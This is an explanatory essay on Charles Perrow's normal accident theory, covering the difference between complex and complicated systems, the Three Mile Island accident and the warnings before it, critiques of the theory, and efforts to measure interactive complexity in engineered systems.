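# Complex or Merely Complicated: Unforeseen Interactions in Engineered Systems and How Regulators Misjudge Them

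## What makes a system complex rather than complicated?

A complicated system has many parts or steps, but its designers planned how these affect one another, and its operators can see and understand the effects. In the study of industrial accidents, a complex system is one whose parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways, however many parts it has. The distinction owes most to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who began work in 1979 on a position paper about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That work grew into a book, *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 and enlarged in 1999. Its thesis, known as normal accident theory, is that in certain systems several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that neither designers nor operators anticipated, and that no amount of care can rule this out altogether.

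A system's size and technical sophistication have little to do with whether it is complex. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, remarks that the production of F-16 fighter planes is "anything but simple, though it is linear". "Linear" is Perrow's opposite of "complex", and the factory is linear because its many exacting steps follow a planned order. That makes it complicated but not complex. Perrow classes a university as complex, although it has few components and little advanced technology by the standards of large organisations. The label applies to an activity, so it can change when an aircraft leaves the factory. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, lists aircraft in flight among the systems that are both complex and prone to spreading failures.

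### Linear and complex interactions

One part's effect on another is a linear interaction if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if it falls outside that sequence but is easy to see. Perrow's example of the second kind is a crane holding a load over a boiler. If the cable fails, the operator knows at once what will happen, even though the accident is not part of the production sequence. Operators can therefore try to keep loads clear of the boiler, and designers can weigh the cost of covering or moving it.

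People cannot foresee a complex interaction in this way. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned or unfamiliar interactions whose consequences are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Often nobody intended the link, but sometimes a designer put it there and everyone has since forgotten it. Perrow's example is a set of valves that can bring demineralised water into a reactor's containment building for maintenance crews, who use it so rarely that people forget it is there. In either case, the people present face trouble they cannot interpret, sometimes because no instrument shows the link and sometimes because they see the evidence and do not believe it.

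Perrow's encyclopedia article pairs the traits that push a system towards one end or the other.

| Towards complex | Towards linear |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts apart in space |
| Shared ("common-mode") connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few substitutes | Easy substitutes |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls that interact | Separate controls, one purpose each |
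| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Unplanned interactions caused by proximity are the easiest to picture. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans, grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash opened where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster. It then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but they were close enough for one to affect the other. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and shut it again, believing oil vapour was the cause. The explosions actually came from three small, supposedly empty gas cylinders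 that someone had sensibly stored just inside the door.

A shared connection lets one failure affect several parts at once. Perrow complains that pools of spent nuclear fuel sit on top of power plants for no engineering reason, so a power failure or a malfunction in the plant can endanger the pool as well. The environment is the most general shared connection, since a flood, cold weather or an earthquake affects many components together. Even the most linear system therefore has at least one source of complex interactions.

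Feedback loops arise in chemical plants that save fuel by piping waste heat from one stage to an earlier one. A downstream disturbance can then travel back upstream and alter the conditions that produced it. The heat exchange also makes the process harder to understand. At one plant that Perrow describes, the start-up procedure was written as if lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly change the temperature at the exit of the reformer, a furnace in which gas reacts. Over part of the range it did not, because surplus fuel passed unburned into another section. An operator who watched only the exit temperature could easily misjudge how far to cut the pressure.

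A false warning of missile attack at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, illustrates indirect information. A device continually sent test messages to the command posts in the format of a real warning, with the number of missiles set at zero. A 46-cent chip failed and changed the zero to a two. NORAD's staff knew what they had told the equipment to send, but they had no monitor that displayed what it was sending. Perrow compares this with a warning light at Three Mile Island that showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position. The false alarm also involved a kind of shared connection, since tests and real warnings used the same message format.

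### Tight and loose coupling

Complex interactions explain how trouble starts and why it baffles people. Coupling determines how fast and how far it spreads. Perrow took the word from mechanics, where it means that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two items, a definition *When accidents are normal* quotes from the book. Trouble in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly reaches others, while a loosely coupled system has enough slack, delay or alternatives to absorb or isolate it.

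Time comes first in Perrow's list of traits. Reactions in a chemical plant are almost instantaneous and cannot be delayed for a meeting, whereas a university can postpone or reverse a mistaken decision. The order of steps also matters. Students can take many courses in a different sequence, but a tightly coupled process has one fixed sequence and usually only one route to its product. An organisation with slack can waste some supplies, equipment or labour without much harm. Perrow also considers whether substitutes are available. A university that loses a dean, for example, can appoint another.

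Designers of tightly coupled systems must therefore plan every buffer and substitute in advance, such as a reactor's emergency pumps and reserve coolant, because operators will have little chance to improvise, though they will have some. At Three Mile Island, operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for the task. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. In loosely coupled systems, however, designers who count on improvisation often leave out even obvious safety devices.

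Engineers can also deliberately loosen the coupling in a system. Dulac and colleagues describe how air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, limits the handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow likewise holds that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible.

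Coupling and complexity may not be separate properties. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, but they define a tightly coupled part as one with tight links to many other parts, so their definition already includes the number of connections. Perrow defines coupling by time, sequence and slack, so a system with few, well-understood connections can still be tightly coupled. His chart depends on systems being able to have one property without the other.

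### The four cells of Perrow's chart

The chart plots interactions from linear on the left to complex on the right and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top, which gives four cells.

Perrow puts dams at the top left because they are tightly coupled but their interactions are linear. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening, even if they can do nothing about it, but they cannot isolate the failure, so it brings down other parts. Assembly lines are at the bottom left, loosely coupled and linear, because a breakdown halfway along will not interact in a surprising way with one near the end. Universities are at the bottom right. Their interactions are complex, and they even value unexpected ones, but they have so much slack that these seldom do harm. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions and aircraft are at the top right, where interactions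 are complex and coupling is tight. In these systems, an unforeseen combination of faults can both confuse operators and develop faster than they can respond.

Perrow classified these systems by judgement, not always consistently; attempts to measure the two properties came later. His book describes mining as fairly loosely coupled and "a bit more complex" than linear, because gas and pressure spread along unforeseen paths through shafts and tunnels, but the encyclopedia article lists it with manufacturing and dams among the linear systems. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a short notice of the book from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, applies the scheme to medicine. It classifies many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

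Whether a system is complex also depends on where one draws its boundary. A dam is linear if considered only as a structure of earth or concrete. But in the ten years after engineers dammed the Colorado River in 1935, some 6,000 minor earthquakes struck a region that had previously had none, because the new reservoir, Lake Mead, had put ten cubic miles of water on the rocks below. Perrow uses the term "eco-system accident" for cases in which a system turns out to be linked to surroundings that its designers had not considered. The chart doesn't show this risk, because anyone who places a dot marked "dam" on it has already assumed what the dam includes.

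A system can also move from one cell to another. Perrow observes that most systems become less complex over time, and he gives the example of the jet engine, which he describes as less complex and more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

Perrow warns that linear interactions predominate in every system, including a nuclear plant, and that complex ones are few even where they matter most. Strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex. "Complex system" is shorthand for a system with more than the usual share of complex interactions, so systems differ in degree. An inspector who finds that nearly everything in a plant behaves as planned has therefore learned very little about where the plant belongs in Perrow's scheme.

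### Two kinds of accident

A component failure accident happens when one part fails, or when several parts fail in a chain that anyone could have foreseen. A system accident is, in Perrow's words, the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (quoted in a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*). "Component" here covers design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment, so a badly written manual can be one of the failures.

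Perrow also calls a system accident a "normal accident," and the adjective has caused confusion. He uses "normal" to mean that the character of the system makes such accidents inevitable, regardless of how often they occur. He compares them to death, which is normal even though it happens to each person only once. Because they require a particular combination of circumstances, system accidents seldom happen, and component failure accidents are far more common.

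They also account for most of the famous disasters. Perrow does not count the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents because, he argues, designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) also excludes the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, since the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The essay describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but the system still fails.

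The definition in the book concerns only the structure of the failure. The later wording is stricter because it adds a condition about people's conduct, even though careless people can still be caught by a combination that no one could have foreseen. The added condition also makes the theory harder to test, because investigators of a large disaster nearly always find some negligence, which excludes the case.

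There are narrower objections. Perrow writes that interactive complexity and tight coupling will inevitably "produce" an accident. The note *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects that these are standing conditions, which cannot produce an event unless another event sets it off. This is correct, but Perrow can answer that the small failures that occur in any system provide the trigger. Dulac and colleagues raise the more damaging point that an accident can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed and are each working as intended. A definition based on multiple failures excludes these cases, even though the idea of interactive complexity fits them well.

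### The words in systems science

Before Perrow, the mathematician Weaver (1948) argued in *Science and Complexity* that the number of parts is a poor guide to complexity. His example was a billiard table. Classical mechanics can follow one ball and, with growing difficulty, two or three, but ten or fifteen take too much work to be practical. With millions of balls the problem gets easier, because statistics can give the average number that strike a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganised complexity. The method works only while the balls move haphazardly. If they all rolled in parallel, they would never collide and the averages would be useless.

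Weaver placed what he called problems of organised complexity, such as the ageing of an organism or the price of wheat, between the problem of the single ball and that of the millions. They may involve many variables or only a moderate number. Their essential feature is that the variables are interrelated "into an organic whole", so one can neither isolate two of them nor average over them all. Weaver did not distinguish "complex" from "complicated", as later writers would, and described the factors behind the price of wheat as interrelated in a "complicated" fashion.

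The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon asked how systems of organised complexity hold together. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system roughly as "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way", and argues that most complex systems in nature consist of subsystems within subsystems. Simon illustrated the advantage of this structure with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each build watches of about 1,000 parts and are repeatedly interrupted by the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch.

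Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. Tempus's chance of finishing a watch without interruption is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 44 in a million. Hora's chance of doing the same for a ten-part unit is 0.99 to the power ten, or about nine in ten. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he loses only about five parts' work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon calculated from these ratios that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long. Both men's watches have the same number of parts, so the difference comes entirely from how the parts are grouped.

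Simon made the grouping precise with the idea of a nearly decomposable system. An example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature. In a square table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and all the other numbers are zero or small. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

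In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow later credited Simon with pointing out the contrast between integrated and modular organisation, and recommended modules because a failure in one will not cascade through the others. But Simon's table records only the links that an analyst knows about. A table for the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have had a zero for the effect of the cargo tank on the engine room, and that zero would have been wrong. Near-decomposability protects a system only if its modules stay separate under conditions that the designers did not consider.

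Engineers were explicitly contrasting "complicated" with "complex" systems by the early 2000s. In *Engineering complex systems*, the chemical engineer Ottino (2004) used an elaborate mechanical watch with about a thousand parts as the model of a complicated system. One can understand each part in isolation and reassemble the watch from its parts. A single key defect may stop it, and it does not adapt. Ottino counted ecosystems, the web and the American power grid as complex systems, whose hallmarks are adaptation, self-organisation and emergence. Emergence is order that appears without a central authority to impose it. Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Introduction*, also distinguished complicated from complex systems for an audience of engineers.

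A similar contrast reached management through Cynefin, the consultant Dave Snowden's scheme for matching decision-making methods to kinds of situation. According to Conversational Leadership, people can fully model and understand a complicated system, but they can understand a complex one only by interacting with it, because it learns and adapts. The typical mistake is to treat a social problem as if it needed a technical repair.

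Writers have never used "complex" and "complicated" uniformly. Simon's watches and Ottino's have the same number of parts, yet Simon calls his complex, while Ottino treats his as a prime example of a merely complicated system. *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Simon never adopted the assumptions of complex adaptive systems theory and was still thinking in terms of hierarchy and near-decomposability in 1996.

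Perrow uses "complex" differently from Ottino and Cynefin, and the difference matters for safety. For them, complexity generally means that many agents adapt to one another, as in a market or an ecosystem. For Perrow, a fixed machine can be complex. A nuclear reactor is built from purpose-made parts and does not reorganise itself, so by Ottino's criteria it looks complicated. Perrow puts it in the most dangerous cell of his chart because its pipes, valves and gauges can interact in ways that no one designed. In his account, adaptation often helps, since systems become more loosely coupled as they evolve, and operators or even customers find unplanned ways around a failure. Someone who treated adaptive agents as the sign of complexity would therefore worry about a university but overlook the danger of a reactor.

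## How did small faults combine at Three Mile Island?

The accident that led Perrow to his theory began shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in the second of two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Metropolitan Edison ran the plant, and Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

The reactor heated water in a primary circuit, where high pressure normally kept it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated the water in a separate secondary circuit (the feedwater), which turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tank on the primary circuit, the pressurizer, normally held water in its lower half and steam above. The steam acted as a cushion, and operators set the pressure of the whole circuit by heating or cooling the pressurizer's contents. A relief valve on the pressurizer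 let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

### The first thirteen seconds

The trouble started in the condensate polisher, a unit that removes impurities from the feedwater. According to the summary of Perrow's chapter in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, perhaps a cup of water leaked past its seals and probably caused a false signal that stopped two feedwater pumps. The turbine shut down automatically. This didn't seem alarming to the crew because the polishers had tripped the plant twice before.

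Emergency feedwater pumps then started, and an operator confirmed that they were running. But no water reached the steam generators, because someone had closed valves on the supply lines for a test two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. Two lights on the control panel could have revealed this, but a repair tag covered one of them. The crew took eight minutes to find the closed valves. Babcock & Wilcox's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other firms' designs, so the plant had very little margin for delay.

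With nothing to carry its heat away, the primary circuit grew hotter and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down by inserting its control rods. This stopped the chain reaction, but the radioactive fission products kept giving off heat, as they do for days after any shutdown. Once the pressure had dropped enough, the control system signalled the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it.

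The control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The same valve had failed once before in this reactor, when the control room had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The indicator added after that failure registered only the signal sent to the valve. All four failures (the lost feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator) occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

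### Two hours of misleading signs

After about two minutes, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that forces cold water into the primary circuit. This was the right response to a leak. But the operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit had begun to boil, and the pockets of steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators inferred it from the pressurizer, where the rising level suggested that the core was well covered.

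The operators' training had taught them to fear too much water. If the pressurizer fills completely, or "goes solid", it loses its steam cushion, and a pressure surge can then break pipes. So they cut back the injection while the core was losing water. The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* relays the judgement of Mike Derivan, a shift supervisor at another plant of the same make, that they did exactly what their training prescribed for low pressure combined with a high pressurizer level. Even a Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed the operators called the indicators' behaviour "a mysterious performance".

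Several other signs pointed to the open valve or the damage it was doing, but the crew found ordinary explanations for them or did not pursue them. The drain pipe behind the valve was hot, but its temperature readings were already unreliable because the valve had leaked for weeks. The crew attributed the heat to the valve's brief opening at the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. About 32 minutes in, the thermometers at the core outlet went past the top of their 700°F range, and the operators concluded that the instruments had failed. Six minutes later, the crew switched off pumps that had been draining water from the floor of the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where so much water was coming from. Meanwhile, so many alarms were sounding that operators turned some off, and the computer's printout at one point fell an hour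 and a half behind.

Steam in the circuit made the main coolant pumps shake, so the crew shut them down to prevent damage. The pumps had been carrying some heat away even while moving a mixture of steam and water, and without them the upper part of the core was soon dry. The leak ended after about 140 minutes, when a man who had just arrived suspected that the relief valve was leaking and had the crew close a second valve behind it. By then the circuit had lost some 32,000 gallons, about a third of its coolant. The crew still did not realise how much of the core was uncovered, and they did not restore steady cooling until that evening.

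Meanwhile, the fuel's hot zirconium cladding had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. Some of it escaped into the containment building and ignited that afternoon, raising the pressure to about half the building's design pressure. An operator later testified that "we kind of wrote it off," treating the pressure spike as a possible instrument fault.

### Perrow's reading

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked for his help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. In the book that followed, he concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Three of the four failures had happened before, as *Accidents, Normal* points out, and the crew could easily have handled any of them separately.

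Operators could not make sense of the faults in combination because each one hid another or made its symptoms look harmless. The indicator concealed the stuck valve. Operators attributed the hot drain pipe to the older leak, and the stuck valve itself produced the high water level that seemed to rule out a loss of coolant. An operator who knew about any one of these faults would have read the other signs differently.

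In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow disputed the manufacturer's account. Babcock & Wilcox told a press conference that a single valve had failed, that the plant had a planned remedy, and that the operators had not followed it. Perrow called this kind of accident "discrete". He argued that owners prefer this explanation when they cannot blame an act of God, because they can fix the part or retrain the crew and carry on. He replied that many things had failed at once, including the polisher's check valve, a tank's level gauge and the computer's printer. A backup cooling route also leaked so badly that the crew did not dare to use it.

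Perrow believed that training could not have prepared the crew for this. Operators practised responding to accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated, which usually had one main cause. Their training did not cover accidents with several causes, because the possible combinations were almost limitless. Faced with something new, they relied on familiar explanations. One supervisor testified that the crew knew they were experiencing something different, but made each decision "based on something we knew about".

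Perrow also objected that investigators judge operator error by the outcome. They call a decision an error after the plant is wrecked, even if the operator followed procedure, but nobody records a mistake or a success when an operator breaks procedure and the plant recovers. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, who studied the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), likewise concluded that the human errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" and blamed equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training.

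The argument that four failures interacted is weaker than the argument in the operators' defense. The closed feedwater valves distracted the crew for eight minutes, but investigators did not consider them an important cause of the damage to the core. The indicator worked as its designers had wired it. That leaves a stuck valve, a misleading light and a misleading water level, followed by a trained response that made the leak far worse. The interaction still baffled everyone in the control room, but it involved few enough elements for an engineer to work it out in advance.

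### The Kemeny Commission on the regulator

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It criticized the NRC, the federal agency that licensed the plant, most harshly.

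The agency and the industry had concentrated on large equipment failures, especially the sudden rupture of a big coolant pipe. Such a break would leave people no time to act, so automatic equipment had to deal with it, and safety analysis became largely a study of equipment. Regulators assumed that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive anything smaller. The Commission found this assumption wrong because a small leak develops slowly and its outcome depends on what operators understand and do, which the regulator had paid little attention to. Combinations of minor faults are also much more likely than a large rupture, so the Commission wanted them studied thoroughly.

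The NRC reserved its strictest scrutiny for equipment it classed as "safety-related". The relief valve did not qualify, because operators could close a second valve behind it if it stuck open. The second valve did not qualify either, because it had the relief valve in front of it. Each decision made sense for its own valve, but together they left the whole leak path outside the strictest review. The Commission also warned that the NRC's rules had grown so voluminous that complying with them could distract people from safety.

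The Commission concluded that "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes" the agency could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Devanney quotes this passage in *TMI Lessons* to complain that the proposed remedies were feeble, since replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator or gathering the staff on one site would leave the agency's incentives unchanged. Perrow complained instead that the Commission, by singling out one utility, had let off the others, including the older Indian Point plant near New York City, which was exempt from some newer safety requirements. Yet the Commission was closer to Perrow on the central matter than he acknowledged. Both held that small faults, people and their interaction had produced the accident, and that the regulator had been looking elsewhere. They disagreed about whether better regulation could prevent another accident.

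### The warnings from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost feedwater too. The relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the first twenty minutes or so as virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. Then Derivan, the shift supervisor, realised what was happening and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only about nine per cent of full power, so its core had much less heat to shed, and it suffered no damage.

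Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelly to investigate. He concluded that the operators had cut the injection too early and proposed that the company warn every plant with similar equipment. His superior, Dunn, took up the case in a memo, writing that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. According to Perrow, one engineer misread the memo and dismissed it. The training department said operators already knew not to cut the injection. The memo also went to the customer service division, which was concerned with interruptions to service, because a pressurizer that goes solid can keep a plant shut for a long time. Months later, an engineer met the responsible manager, Karrasch, at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. The company sent the warning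 soon after the Three Mile Island accident.

A second warning, independent of Davis-Besse, came from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering buying a similar reactor. He worked out on paper how a leak could raise the pressurizer level while the core lost water, and how operators would then be tempted to cut the injection. The NRC had his report in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox had it in April 1978. The company replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

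The sociologist Andrew Hopkins bases his reply to Perrow mainly on this history. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that the accident was foreseeable and that management failures readily explain it, especially failures to pass on information. He adds that the same explanation fits a wide variety of disasters, while Perrow's theory fits few, and that Three Mile Island was supposed to be its best example. Hopkins also thinks that Perrow mainly wanted to lift the blame from front-line operators. He is right that an explanation based on management does this equally well, since operators who never received the warning can hardly be blamed for ignoring it.

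*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar line without rejecting Perrow. It treats the accident as a case of "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could use it. It adds that staff had grown used to handling minor anomalies through informal workarounds. Perrow's own account supports this. He reports that operators were bypassing a tank whose safety disc had burst weeks earlier, and that a pump which had started by itself a month before was still awaiting repair.

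### Unforeseen by whom?

Perrow knew about both warnings and described them at length, so the dispute is over what they prove. He argued that people recognise a warning only after the accident, and called the warnings of a normal accident "socially constructed". Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. The relief valve alone had failed at least eleven times at other plants. Karrasch told the Commission that communication had not failed. He said the memo had a lower priority than the work that new NRC safety standards had forced on his office. Perrow agreed, and thought the priority looked wrong only in hindsight.

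The argument works better for the 2,000 reports than for the memo. Kelly and Dunn picked out the Davis-Besse incident without hindsight, understood the interaction, and repeatedly asked for a specific change to the instructions. Their warning stalled because nobody with authority settled the question. The company had well over a year to act, so the tight coupling that gave the operators only minutes does not explain the delay.

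Whether the interaction counts as unforeseen depends on which of Perrow's two claims is being tested. The first is that a normal accident is "incomprehensible for some critical period of time" to the people who must deal with it, a phrase *Book Review Normal Accidents* quotes from the book. Three Mile Island meets this condition, even though Michelson, an engineer in another state, had written about the interaction beforehand. Perrow's second claim, that such accidents are inevitable, needs a stronger condition. *Accidents, Normal* requires failures to interact in ways that "could not be anticipated by designers, procedures, or training". Michelson had anticipated the central interaction, it had already occurred at Davis-Besse, and a procedure could have covered it. On this definition Hopkins is right, and Perrow's 1981 statement that the accident was "not a preventable one" is too strong.

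Perrow's later requirement that everyone must have tried hard to be safe further weakens his own example. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. It maintains that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but that is a prediction about other accidents, which the events of 28 March cannot establish.

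In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) disputes the assumption that every technological failure reflects an error and is foreseeable in principle, and proposes the name "epistemic accident" for the exceptions. Three Mile Island is not a good candidate, because the relevant knowledge existed but had not reached the people who needed it. The difference matters for regulators. An agency that already holds a report like Michelson's needs a way to recognise its importance and act on it, but handling reports better will not reveal an interaction that nobody has imagined.

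Even so, passing on the warning would have been less simple than it looks in retrospect. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts had resisted the memo because they feared that continued injection would make the pressurizer go solid, and at least one NRC expert shared that fear. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed with a member of the Commission that operators must decide whether to cut the injection before they can know that it is the wrong decision. After the accident, the company told operators to keep injecting. Perrow reports that these new instructions proved dangerous when the crew of another plant followed them several months later, and that the experts revised them back towards the old ones.

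## Can interactive complexity be measured?

Michelson had foreseen the interaction that baffled the operators at Three Mile Island, so a theory about unforeseen interactions has to specify whose foresight counts. Hopkins (1999) objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. Kates complained that, without clear criteria for complexity and coupling, Perrow's examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective" (quoted in Sammarco, 2003, *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*).

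Sammarco, an engineer who studied mine safety for the US government, gives the example of a machine that a worker switches from automatic to manual mode to clear a jam. When the worker switches it back, the machine resumes from its last automatic position, and its rotating parts injure the worker. The worker expected it to continue from its last manual position, and so sees a system accident. The designer sees operator error, because the machine worked as designed, and a manager may see a need for more training. Strictly, this is not a system accident under Perrow's definition, because no part of the machine failed. But people could disagree in the same way about what was expected in any accident.

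If surprise is the test of complexity, a system can be tested only after it has surprised someone. *Accidents, Normal* recounts that federal safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. They returned afterwards, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The article also reports that many computer systems failed at the turn of the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated and no larger accident followed. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. His inference is reasonable, but if an accident shows that a system was complex and tightly coupled, and the absence of one shows that it was not, no accident record could count against the theory.

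The same risk arises with aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which some researchers have cited as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. They rightly base this on how the systems work rather than on their safety record, but they still rely on judgement. A measure would settle such disputes only if someone could calculate it from the design, before any accident.

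The simplest candidate measure counts how many of Perrow's traits a system has. Sammarco attributes roughly this view to Sharit, who modelled an emergency health care system. Sammarco objects that it gives every trait equal weight, and compares it to judging a program's complexity by its number of lines.

### Dependency matrices and propagation cost

Software offers a better starting point because a computer can extract many of the connections between a program's parts directly from its code. Engineers record them in a dependency matrix, a square table with the same parts listed down the side and across the top. A mark in a cell can mean that a change to the part in that row directly affects the part in that column. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the pairs connected in two steps, and further multiplications give those connected in three, four and so on. Together, the matrices show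 which parts each part can reach, directly or indirectly.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used such matrices to compare software products. Their measure, "propagation cost", is the share of ordered pairs of parts in which a change to the first can reach the second, directly or indirectly. Each part counts as reaching itself.

Suppose a system has six parts, A to F, and therefore 36 ordered pairs. At first it has only three one-way links, from A to B, C to D and E to F. Each part reaches itself, which gives six pairs, and the links add three more, so the propagation cost is 9 out of 36, or 25%. An engineer then adds links one at a time, from B to C, D to E and F back to A.

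| Links in place | Pairs that can be reached | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| B to C added | 13 of 36 | 36% |
| D to E added | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| F to A added, closing the ring | 36 of 36 | 100% |

The propagation cost quadruples even though the number of parts stays the same. The first new link adds four reachable pairs, while the last adds 15 because it turns a chain into a loop and lets a change at F travel back to every earlier part. An engineer who judged each link separately would see three similar modifications.

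MacCormack and colleagues applied the measure to the Linux operating system, which open-source developers had built, and the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's proprietary product. They chose versions with similar numbers of source files. Linux was more modular, meaning its parts fell into more separate groups, until Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser and made it more modular than Linux. Comparing the two products provides only weak evidence about open-source development, since an operating system and a browser do different jobs. The redesign is more informative because it concerns a single product, and it shows that engineers can greatly change how far effects spread without changing what the product is for. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak later applied a related method, based on directed network graphs, to a large sample of software releases.

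Propagation cost still does not measure interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. The six-part chain in the third row of the table resembles an assembly line, in which each station affects all the later ones. Perrow classed assembly lines as linear, yet this chain scores 58%, more than twice as much as the three separate pairs. A one-way chain of any length scores above 50%. The measure shows how far an effect can travel, but not whether anyone would be surprised by it. It also omits time and slack, so it cannot distinguish a link that acts within seconds from one that leaves a week for repairs.

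Adding different properties into a single score can also hide conflicts between them. The engineers David Broniatowski and Joel Moses treat flexibility, complexity and controllability as separate properties of a design, and relate flexibility to the number of alternative paths through it. Suppose a reservoir feeds three pumps, each of which supplies three different tanks. This layout has 12 links and nine routes, one from the reservoir to each tank. If engineers connect every pump to all nine tanks, there are 30 links and 27 routes. Each tank can now survive the loss of two pumps, which loosens the coupling, but dirt in any one pump can reach nine tanks instead of three. Someone also has to control which routes are open. By Perrow's criteria, the new layout is safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

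### Wolf's test on refineries

None of these calculations shows that complex systems have more accidents. Frederick Wolf tested whether they do by studying American oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He remarked that there had been very few tests of Perrow's theory since 1984. Most of the evidence consisted of case studies of accidents, and *Accidents, Normal* itself points out their weakness. Investigators find conditions A and B at the scene and blame them, but no one examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. Wolf avoided this problem by sampling refineries rather than accidents.

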